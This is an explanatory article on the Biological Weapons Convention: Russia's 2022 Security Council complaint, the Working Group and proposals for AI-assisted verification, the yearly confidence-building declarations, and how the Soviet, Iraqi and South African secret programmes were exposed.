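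In October Russia took the case to the UN Security Council, making the first complaint by any state under Article VI. Its 310-page dossier repeated what it had shown the parties in September. It also proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission of inquiry and report by 30 November. A senior UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

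The Council voted on 2 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) lists two votes in favour, from Russia and China, and three against, from the United States, Britain and France. The other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

Most of the states that abstained had definite views. Ireland called the proposed investigation neither justifiable nor useful. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires, and that no commission could do the work in 28 days. Norway did not want to set a bad precedent, and objected that the state making the complaint had also drafted the resolution on it. India and Brazil said the episode showed the need for a binding verification protocol.

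Russia's draft also exposed a gap in the treaty, because Article VI does not set out how the Council should investigate. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) points out that someone would first have had to write a mandate and procedures, and that the parties have never given a complainant the right to choose the investigators or set their deadline. Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine, and the commission it wanted would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

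The procedures had some value because they let the United States and Ukraine answer the charges in front of other governments. States also published more than 70 working papers from the September meeting, which made it far more open than the 1997 meeting. Few governments believed Russia, but no neutral investigator had examined the laboratories, so there was no finding that every party had to accept. A state falsely accused under the BWC has no sure way to clear its name, and Lentzos notes that nothing prevents Russia from repeating its accusations.

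Even at this point, the parties kept up their routine support for the treaty. On 1 November 2022, the day before the Security Council vote, a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted its yearly resolution on the BWC without a vote, as it usually does. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the only new paragraph was about the September meeting.

### The Working Group and the offer of AI verification

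The next review conference opened in Geneva four weeks later. Russia announced that it would form a regional group consisting only of itself, which the final document "notes" without comment, according to CBW Events. The conference nevertheless agreed to set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the seven areas in the group's mandate, including compliance and verification. The mandate put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001.

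The group has spent much of its effort on two proposed bodies, one to review scientific developments that bear on the treaty and another to organise cooperation and assistance under Article X. The group works by consensus, and as in the protocol talks, delegations have treated the two proposals as a package that has to balance.

The group had been meeting for more than two years when President Donald Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the BWC as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". He wrote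 that no expert expected AI to fix that by itself, but that the speech was a rare signal of interest from a government that had resisted verification for decades. He urged diplomats to use that interest before it faded.

Very little came of Trump's idea of using AI for verification, as Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, recounts in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it. The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper on the idea to the Working Group in December. American officials instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification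 only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When a member of the audience asked how to make AI verification effective and keep people's trust in it, the speakers avoided the question.

Most of DiNanno's suggestions would help a government carry out its own duties. Flagging research might also raise suspicions about another country, and Fluegel mentions scanning public sources for hints of a secret programme. These uses would be monitoring, whereas verification would also require the parties to agree on what information each must provide and who would judge it. The Lieber Institute noted in February 2026 that the parties would have to negotiate any such system themselves. A better AI model would not remove the need for that negotiation, because a state with a secret laboratory would still control which of its records others could analyse.

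Meanwhile the Working Group had failed to finish its report. When its seventh session closed on 12 December 2025, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of the text. Guthrie writes that Iran repeatedly tried to insert positions that no other delegation had supported. The revised draft, which ran to 33 pages, included a proposal for another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, some of which might be legally binding.

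The group scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026. In February its Brazilian chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, joked about the lack of compromise, Guthrie reports. Delegates made more progress in August, when they worked mostly in small groups. By the end of that session they had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the text, by the support unit's calculation, but they still had not resolved their long-running dispute over export controls.

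By then the group had five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the departing Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates that without agreement in December the process "risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks after such a failure. A few delegates, speaking in a personal capacity, had begun to ask whether to move some of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which contains no promise to share technology and so would not require the same bargain.

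The final session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. The draft offered further talks on verification. Even full agreement would produce only recommendations, which the 2027 review conference would then have to adopt, also by consensus.

### Survival and effectiveness

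A treaty may last because it restrains its members, or because it requires so little of them that none has a reason to leave. The BWC's survival is compatible with both explanations. A government without biological weapons gives up nothing by belonging, and one that has them in secret gives up little more, since it faces no inspectors and would attract suspicion by withdrawing. The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union's secret programme, so its survival cannot be evidence that the parties comply.

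American policy in 2001 illustrates why it matters how much a treaty burdens its members. Six days after the review conference broke up, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, because it stood in the way of missile defences he wanted to build. His administration opposed almost every proposal for strengthening the BWC, but it did not try to leave that treaty, which imposed almost no burden as long as nobody added inspections.

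Low cost does not explain everything that governments have done. Russia went to considerable trouble to accuse its enemies of breaking the BWC, and they went to considerable trouble to reply. Such accusations are useful as propaganda only if people think biological weapons are disgraceful. This suggests that being caught with them would damage a state's reputation, and fear of that damage may have restrained some governments. But the same fear also gives a government that wants the weapons a reason to hide them.

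The number of members is a poor measure of the treaty's success for a similar reason. The protocol's defenders argued that states intending to cheat would not have joined it. If they were right, a BWC with effective inspections might have had fewer members but restrained them better.

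## Do the yearly declarations build confidence?

Since 1987 the BWC's parties have been supposed to tell one another every year about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. The 1986 review conference adopted these confidence-building measures to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. Experts from 39 states met the following spring to design the forms. Diplomats call a country's completed set of forms its *return*.

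### What the forms ask for

The parties began with four measures. They added three more and a cover sheet in 1991, and dropped one measure in 2011. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes the content of each measure.

| Form | What a government reports | Adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover sheet | Whether it has anything to declare, or anything new, under each form | 1991 |
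| A, part 1 | Name, location and activities of laboratories that meet very high safety standards or specialise in permitted work directly related to the treaty | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence research programmes | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists, such as joint research | 1986 (dropped in 2011) |
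| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | 1991 |

Each declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. A government with nothing to report should still send the cover sheet. The parties have never settled whether they must file. Shearer, Potter and colleagues write in *BWC confidence-building measures* that governments originally called the measures "politically binding", which some delegations take to mean obligatory and others voluntary.

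Until 2006 the United Nations disarmament department collected the returns and printed them as they arrived, in a single document that often ran to more than 1,000 pages in a mix of six languages. It mailed copies to the parties' diplomatic missions and had no explicit authority to remind parties that had failed to file. The support unit now sends reminders and puts the returns on a website, where every party can read all of them but the public can read only those that governments agree to publish.

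Nobody has the job of checking whether the returns are true. The parties allow the support unit to receive, distribute and count them, but not to analyse their contents. Its head, Daniel Feakes, reminded delegates in August 2025 that the measures "were not designed to be tools for assessing compliance", according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). Changing this would require consensus among the parties, and even a modest proposal has met objections. Under the Working Group's draft that summer, the unit would compile "factual information" from the returns. Switzerland wanted it to go beyond statistics and track trends. Iran asked where the information would come from and insisted that the unit should not use open sources (publicly available material such as scientific papers and news reports). Without them,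 the unit could compare a government's return only with other returns.

### Who files, and who publishes

Seventeen states sent returns in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003, two years after the protocol talks collapsed, and then climbed slowly. It first reached half the membership in 2021, when 92 states filed. States sent 104 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, when about 60% of the parties filed. By mid-August 2025 the unit had received 102, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier.

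Much of the recent growth comes from parties filing for the first time. The number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Since 2022 the support unit has held 55 training events, mostly paid for by voluntary contributions from governments. Feakes warned that the progress could reverse if the money stopped.

Most of the states that had never reported by 2021 were small or poor countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Few of them have the kind of laboratory that Form A covers. The group also included larger states, such as Vietnam and Venezuela. North Korea had filed once in 35 years, and Iran had filed 11 times.

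*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a 2026 SIPRI paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, attributes the gaps mainly to a lack of administrative capacity, not to political resistance. The support unit's experience fits this explanation. In late 2024 it polled the officials who handle the returns, and about 60 answered. A third of them spent more than two weeks a year on the returns, and 42% had been handling them for only one or two years. In many countries, the responsible official has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. But the states that don't submit returns have told the unit very little about their reasons, so this explanation comes largely from governments that do submit them.

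Most governments keep their returns from the public. Shearer and colleagues counted 31 public returns among the 104 for 2023. The United States and Belgium each filed two versions that year, one public and one restricted. In August 2025, about 35% of that year's returns were public. Some of the secrecy may be accidental, since several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought governments had chosen the restricted setting years ago and never revisited it.

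Nine states filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Britain, the United States and Russia, counting Soviet declarations as Russia's. The Soviet Union was running a vast illegal weapons programme when it filed its first declaration, so a perfect filing record does not rule one out.

### How good are the returns?

Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024, 38 of them from or working with national delegations. Many worried that returns contained errors or gaps, some of them deliberate. Several said governments report only what they want to, and are unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything others could not find elsewhere.

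Other faults are unintentional. Governments disagree about what counts as biodefence, and translators render the key terms differently. Several delegations said they update the previous year's return, which saves effort but can repeat old mistakes. There is no agreed way to query a return, so a reader who spots a gap often cannot tell whether it is deliberate or an oversight.

The forms are also dated. Form A was designed around laboratories with the highest level of containment, but scientists can do much worrying research at lower levels. Modern methods also need less space and smaller cultures, so readers learn less from floor area and staff numbers than they did in 1991. Disease-tracking websites and databases of scientific papers now provide much of the information requested on Forms B and C, and sooner.

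These are informed opinions, and they do not show how often returns are wrong. Finding that out would require comparing a large sample of returns with independent evidence. Academics cannot see the restricted returns, and few governments seem to be attempting the comparison. In the support unit's poll, 29% of officials said they never looked at other countries' returns, another 30% said they hardly ever did, and only 7% said they read them regularly. The officials polled were responsible for their own countries' returns, so readership elsewhere in government may well be lower.

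### The Soviet and Russian returns

Later disclosures make it possible to check the Soviet returns against what the country was actually doing. At the 1986 conference that created the measures, the Soviet ambassador declared that his country had no biological weapons and did no research aimed at producing them. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) reports that the Soviet Union sent its first return on 13 October 1987, listing five laboratories run by the Ministry of Defence, in Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk.

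A careful reader in 1987 could have learned that the Soviet military ran microbiology laboratories in those five places, which gave other governments names and locations to ask about. But the declarations didn't show what the laboratories were for, because the forms did not yet cover biodefence or past weapons programmes, and microbiology laboratories can be used for both peaceful and weapons work.

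The reader also could not have guessed the size of the programme. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) estimates that it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Many belonged to the agriculture and health ministries or to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Five declared laboratories would be roughly a tenth of the total.

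The civilian side came to light in 1989. Leitenberg credits both that year's Soviet return and the disclosures of Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain. Pasechnik must have contributed more, because he could explain what the laboratories did. Moscow may have added laboratories to its return, but it was still denying that it had a weapons programme.

In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted to "a lag in implementing" the treaty, Russia acknowledged past offensive work in its Form F, which covers past weapons programmes. American officials complained that in some respects the 1992 declaration was a step backwards from the one the Soviet Union had sent in 1988. Leitenberg reports that Russia's April 1994 declaration added nothing about past offensive work.

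Russian officials also contradicted one another in public. A Defence Ministry directorate told the newspaper *Izvestia* that all work on biological weapons had stopped in 1975, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russia Rejects Germ Charges*. In September 1992, the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Also in September, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of ending the programme, said that Russia had never had stockpiles. The American government concluded in January 1993 that the programme had included production, weaponisation and stockpiling.

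Moscow's 1992 declaration disclosed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, a large admission for any government. But the American and British governments had already known the essentials for more than two years, and they had obtained the admission through pressure at the highest level. The declaration recorded what Moscow was by then prepared to concede, but it could not show whether the work had stopped. In April 1994, American officials still believed that part of the programme was running.

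### What the returns are good for

The strongest evidence for the returns is that compiling them helps governments learn about their own countries. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that the process had helped them find out which domestic laboratories and agencies handled dangerous organisms, whom to call there, and where their laws had gaps. By January 2022, 129 parties had named an official contact for the returns. A health ministry that knows the right person in the defence and agriculture ministries is better placed to carry out the treaty, even if no other country reads the returns. Poorer countries also use returns to show donors what help they need, and donors use them to find partners with similar interests.

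The first declaration takes the most work, and many countries keep filing after it. Of the 128 states that had first filed by 2020, 88 went on to file in at least half of the years that followed. Shearer and colleagues see this as a reason to help newcomers, perhaps by letting them complete one form at a time. However, their sample of delegations leans towards willing countries, since 17 of the 23 interviews were with regular reporters, which presumably already thought filing was worth the trouble.

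Returns also give other governments a baseline. The United States could complain about the 1992 return only because it had an earlier one to compare it with. If a laboratory disappears from a country's list, or a biodefence programme suddenly doubles in size, another government can ask a specific question and cite the returns. This benefit is mostly potential, because only a few delegations said they follow up on returns with the government concerned. In the support unit's poll, 77% of officials saw value in discussing returns collectively, but the parties have no forum for doing so.

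### Whom do they reassure?

A yearly declaration should change a reader's mind about a country only if a government with a secret weapons programme would have filled in the forms differently from an innocent one. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a state is cheating at one in ten, and expects 90% of innocent states to send a tidy, plausible declaration. If 90% of cheats would also send one, receiving it leaves the chance at one in ten. If only 45% of cheats would, the chance falls to about one in nineteen.

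The Soviet record suggests that a state violating the treaty can easily submit plausible declarations. The forms mainly cover things that a government can disclose without revealing a weapons programme, and omissions carry no penalty. A Norwegian declaration reassures readers because they already believe that Norway has no such programme and would report honestly. Readers who distrust Russia have no reason to believe a Russian declaration, and Russia could say the same about an American one.

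False returns do carry some risk. Scientific papers, satellite images and company records are far easier to obtain now than in 1987, so a government that omits a large laboratory may be caught. Each false return is also a specific lie that a defector can expose. The risk of exposure might deter a state with a good reputation to lose, but only if someone compares the returns with the other evidence.

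Governments can also use the forms to cast suspicion. Russia wants a new form for military biological work that parties carry out abroad, which would fit its accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Some experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed saw merit in collecting the information, but several regarded the proposal as politically motivated and feared it would make ordinary scientific aid look sinister. One was interested in it in principle but expected the answers to end up as disinformation.

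### Voluntary visits

Besides submitting written declarations, some governments have held *peer reviews*, in which the host invites experts from other parties to examine how it carries out the treaty and may show them a laboratory. Diplomats class these visits as voluntary transparency exercises. Switzerland told the Working Group in August 2025 that such exercises had proved their value, and complained that the draft section on transparency did not mention them.

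Visits can reveal things that no government would declare. Under heavy pressure, Russia let American and British teams into some non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, and they found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" (quoted by Leitenberg). Visits can also clear a site of suspicion. Western programmes later paid to convert former weapons facilities in Russia to civilian work, and the access that came with the money satisfied outsiders that those sites were doing legitimate research. Leitenberg notes that the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

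In both of those cases the foreigners had some say in where they went. In a peer review the host issues the invitation and decides what to show, so the reviews are likely to attract governments with little to hide. Visitors may still benefit from learning how another country runs its laboratories and getting to know the people in charge, but the reviews do little to settle doubts about a state that never invites anyone.

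### Using AI to write and read returns

Language models are well suited to filling in the forms. Smith and colleagues suggest that a government could connect a model to its secure files of laws, laboratory licences and past returns. The model could extract the relevant facts from scanned documents, draft the text and flag inconsistencies, such as a laboratory listed last year but missing this year. An official would check the result before sending it. Smith and colleagues reported in March 2026 that nobody had yet used AI tools this way for the BWC, although customs and financial regulators already use similar ones.

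If they are right that states fail to report mainly because they lack staff, this tool could raise participation considerably. They also propose a shared digital ledger that stores a time-stamped fingerprint of each document, so readers could check whether anyone had altered an old return. Neither tool would make a government declare a secret laboratory.

Comparing returns from different countries is more contentious. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a voluntary one-year pilot in which an AI system would compare returns with public data such as patents, budgets and procurement notices. It might flag, for instance, a busy laboratory that had abruptly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each flag. The country concerned would see the reasoning and could reply in writing before anyone began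 formal consultations under the treaty.

The same article identifies a serious bias in this scheme. A system that works from public information would raise the most questions about open countries, because they supply the most material. The article cites a support unit report in which 74 of 113 returns were restricted. Governments could reduce the bias by giving the system the restricted returns too, but many would hesitate to hand them to a company's software. For that reason, the automatic translation that the support unit added to its website in 2024 was to cover only public returns.

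Smith and colleagues doubt that AI analysis could establish whether a state was complying. Public data on biology are patchy and easy to misread. The BWC also has no body that could hear a challenge to an AI system's findings. Smith and colleagues think that without agreed standards for choosing data and testing models, AI could deepen disagreements between governments. A suspicious government could already run its own AI system on the declarations and publish the results.

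AI could also weaken a benefit the returns already provide. Smith and colleagues warn that automation may distance the officials who submit a return from the information in it. Much of the benefit that delegations described came from officials having to telephone other ministries and ask what their laboratories were doing. If a model assembles the answers from a database, a government could file a complete and consistent return while its officials learn little about their own country's laboratories.

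## Which states broke the treaty, and how was it found out?

At least three governments ran secret biological weapons programmes after signing the BWC: the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. All three programmes came to light in the 1990s, so there is now fairly good evidence about how long each stayed hidden and how it was discovered. The United States accuses other governments of breaking the treaty today, but has published little of its evidence.

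### The Soviet programme

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, using naturally occurring microbes. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats in Geneva were moving towards a ban, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger programme around genetic engineering, then a new way to alter an organism's genes directly. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, pieced the decision together largely from interviews with former weapons scientists. The Russian government still keeps the documents secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, dates the Communist Party's approval of the expansion to the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

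A top-secret order of 1971 set up Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the Soviet programme's work. Its cover was believable because the country had a large, genuine biotechnology industry that made medicines and food supplements, but Biopreparat answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons were legal.

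*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, put the peak workforce at roughly 60,000 people. The authorities kept the programme secret by dividing up information about it, and even senior managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn who had ordered it or how the army meant to use the weapons.

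### Sverdlovsk, 1979

An accident gave outsiders their first strong clue that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. In the spring of 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Western newspapers reported the epidemic early in 1980. American officials said that spores had escaped from a military plant, while Soviet officials blamed meat from diseased animals.

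The Soviet story was false but plausible. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. City officials had put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and had seized and burned such meat at road checkpoints. In 1988, nine years after the accident, two Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 of them supposedly intestinal and the rest infections of the skin. Their audience included Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, recall that those of them who attended and questioned the doctors found their case plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

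Meselson asked repeatedly to visit the city and got there with a team in June 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families, the gravestones in a special section of a cemetery, and notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, mainly to find out where each person had been in the days before falling ill.

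The researchers then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of the patients had been inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reserve training that week at an army base inside it. Beyond the city, six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from Compound 19.

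The team used weather records from the local airport to date the release. The reservists' classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first victims fell ill two days later. Between those events, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and for the rest of the month it blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. A cloud of spores released on one windy day would leave the pattern that the team found, whereas contaminated meat would have sickened people wherever they had bought or eaten it. Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in the Los Angeles Times (1994).

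The study proved where the spores came from, but it could not show why the laboratory had them. Officials at the facility told Russian journalists they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty permits. The false explanations are also ambiguous evidence, because a secretive government might lie about any embarrassing accident. Even after 1992, official accounts conflicted. The press quoted President Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. The head of his own disarmament committee then said he doubted it.

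Another American accusation from the same period held up much less well. In 1981 Washington alleged that the Soviet Union had given fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia for use against resistance fighters. NTI records that the United Nations sent two groups of experts, but neither could settle the matter, because they would have needed to arrive soon after an attack and have full access to the sites and the victims. Meselson and other scientists later argued that the "yellow rain" villagers had described was mostly bee droppings. During the 1980s the United States was therefore pressing one charge that turned out to be right about the source and another that many scientists came to reject, and other governments had no reliable way to tell which was which.

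### Defectors, an admission and the failed visits

The West learned about one laboratory from Sverdlovsk, but the scale of the programme became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials then protested to Moscow in private. According to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), internal Kremlin papers show that Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while rejecting these protests.

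Moscow did agree to an exchange of visits. In January 1991 an American and British team toured four Biopreparat sites, and that December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured sites in the United States. Alibek emigrated the following year and gave the Americans a second account of the programme, from a more senior official than the first. By then Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and ordered the work to stop.

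In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement in which Russia promised to open its facilities to Western visitors. Western teams saw some civilian sites, and Russian experts visited drug companies in return. But the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, and the exchange gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Zilinskas blames the Russian Defence Ministry, which kept its biological institutes running and their work secret despite Yeltsin's order.

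After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew the admission, and it has officially maintained since then that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Russia faced few consequences for the retraction because nobody had ever established the facts through a procedure that it had accepted.

### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet Union had as many reasons as the United States to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Some Soviet defence officials said so in the late 1960s, and complained that the old biological programme had produced little of use. They lost the argument to people who had strong reasons for wanting a bigger programme.

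Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, wanted money for modern biology. Soviet leaders had banned orthodox genetics until 1964 in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet scientists had fallen far behind the West. Former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons but knew that the military would pay. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that nobody would fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, believed in it and had an interest in protecting it.

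The Soviet General Staff thought the United States was ahead in the nuclear competition and worried about the long border with China, where Soviet and Chinese troops had fought in 1969. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the weapons might have been meant to attack Americans who survived a nuclear war, or to offset China's advantage in numbers. None of the scientists had the clearance to see a war plan, so they were repeating what military colleagues had told them. Zilinskas adds that Soviet commanders tended to copy any new technology the Americans had, or that they thought the Americans had.

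He also lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as one reason for going ahead. If the treaty had included inspections, they would have changed this part of the calculation most directly.

Many people in the programme also believed that the Americans were cheating. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about secret laboratories had had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda, but Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The usual Soviet explanation was that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Because the treaty had no inspectors, nobody could disprove this,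 and officials who were cheating themselves found it easy to believe that the Americans were too.

American openness did little to change this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research, then complained that the visit was superficial. Two years earlier an American army journal had published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would nearly always have meant the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read it that way.

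The American government also planted false evidence. In passages quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine biological programme. They call it "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets.

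The deception cannot explain why the Soviet programme existed, because the programme was already four decades old by then. Zilinskas thinks that the most senior intelligence officers must have seen raw reports showing that the United States had given up its weapons. They may not have passed these on, because exaggerating American strength was a routine way to win money for new arms. Many of the scientists probably believed that the United States was cheating. That belief helped the generals justify the programme, but Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and the General Staff had other reasons to want it.

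### Iraq

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after the Gulf War, when the Security Council called on it to do so in the ceasefire resolution. Until then it was not a full party, although under international law a government that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose. Iraq revived an earlier biological programme in 1985. By the start of the war in January 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it never used them.

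The ceasefire resolution also created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice. In 1991 Iraq told them it had done only a little military research. Its main production plant, Al Hakam, was in the desert, and officials said it made animal feed. Inspectors visited the plant that year and were suspicious, but they could not prove anything and left it standing.

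UNSCOM made its breakthrough by asking foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq. It learned that the country had imported tonnes more of the nutrients used for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. Iraqi officials gave several explanations, none of them convincing. On 1 July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had produced biological agents, but still denied putting any into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it admitted to the weapons and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

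Iraqi officials, who had earlier deceived the inspectors, said that they had secretly destroyed the weapons in 1991, but they had few records to prove it. The inspectors could not confirm the quantities. American and British leaders treated the lack of proof as evidence of hidden stocks when they argued for war in 2003. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no such stocks and concluded that Iraq had given up its biological programme in the mid-1990s.

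### South Africa

South Africa became a party to the treaty in 1975. In 1981 its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran it through front companies, including Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, which looked like a private animal research firm. The biological work was small compared with the Soviet or Iraqi programme, and much of it was aimed at poisoning individual opponents of the apartheid government.

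President F. W. de Klerk's government ended the project in the early 1990s. In April 1994, shortly before the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power, British and American diplomats privately confronted de Klerk about it. The public learned most of the details later, partly by luck. Police arrested Basson on a drugs charge in 1997 and found trunks full of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on the programme in 1998. A judge acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

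| State | Legal status | Time hidden | What exposed the programme | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Party from 1975 | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force to the first defection, 17 to the official admission | Two defectors, after the Sverdlovsk deaths had raised suspicion | Private protests and a promise of visits, which Russia only partly kept |
| Iraq | Signed in 1972, ratified in 1991 | 10 years, the last four of them under UN inspection | Suppliers' sales records, then a defection | Demolition of its main plant, with UN sanctions still in force |
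| South Africa | Party from 1975 | About 13 years to the first foreign protest, 17 to public hearings | Foreign intelligence, a drugs arrest and a truth commission | Private protests; a court acquitted the project's head |

No government took any of these cases to the Security Council under Article VI. Iraq faced by far the harshest consequences, but the Security Council first imposed sanctions because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the inspectors arrived because it lost the war that followed. The Soviet Union and South Africa escaped public punishment. By the time outsiders had good evidence, the governments responsible were collapsing or handing over power, and foreign leaders had more important matters to discuss with them.

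### Whom does the United States accuse now?

In its compliance report covering 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the treaty. It made weaker findings about China and Iran. All four governments deny breaking the BWC.

The department holds that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological weapons. The published evidence is mostly of secrecy and construction. Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that worked on weapons in Soviet times. It has also made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, and has not shown that it closed key parts of it. Richard Stone's article for *Science*, reposted by Portside as *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed,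 Researchers Say*, mentions satellite images of a new high-containment laboratory at the same site. Russia says it is modernising its defences against biological weapons, and a laboratory of this kind would suit either defensive or weapons work.

The State Department says North Korea has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s and kept its programme after joining the treaty in 1987. The department lists skills and equipment that could support such a programme, including genetic engineering, but does not name a weapons facility or describe a stockpile.

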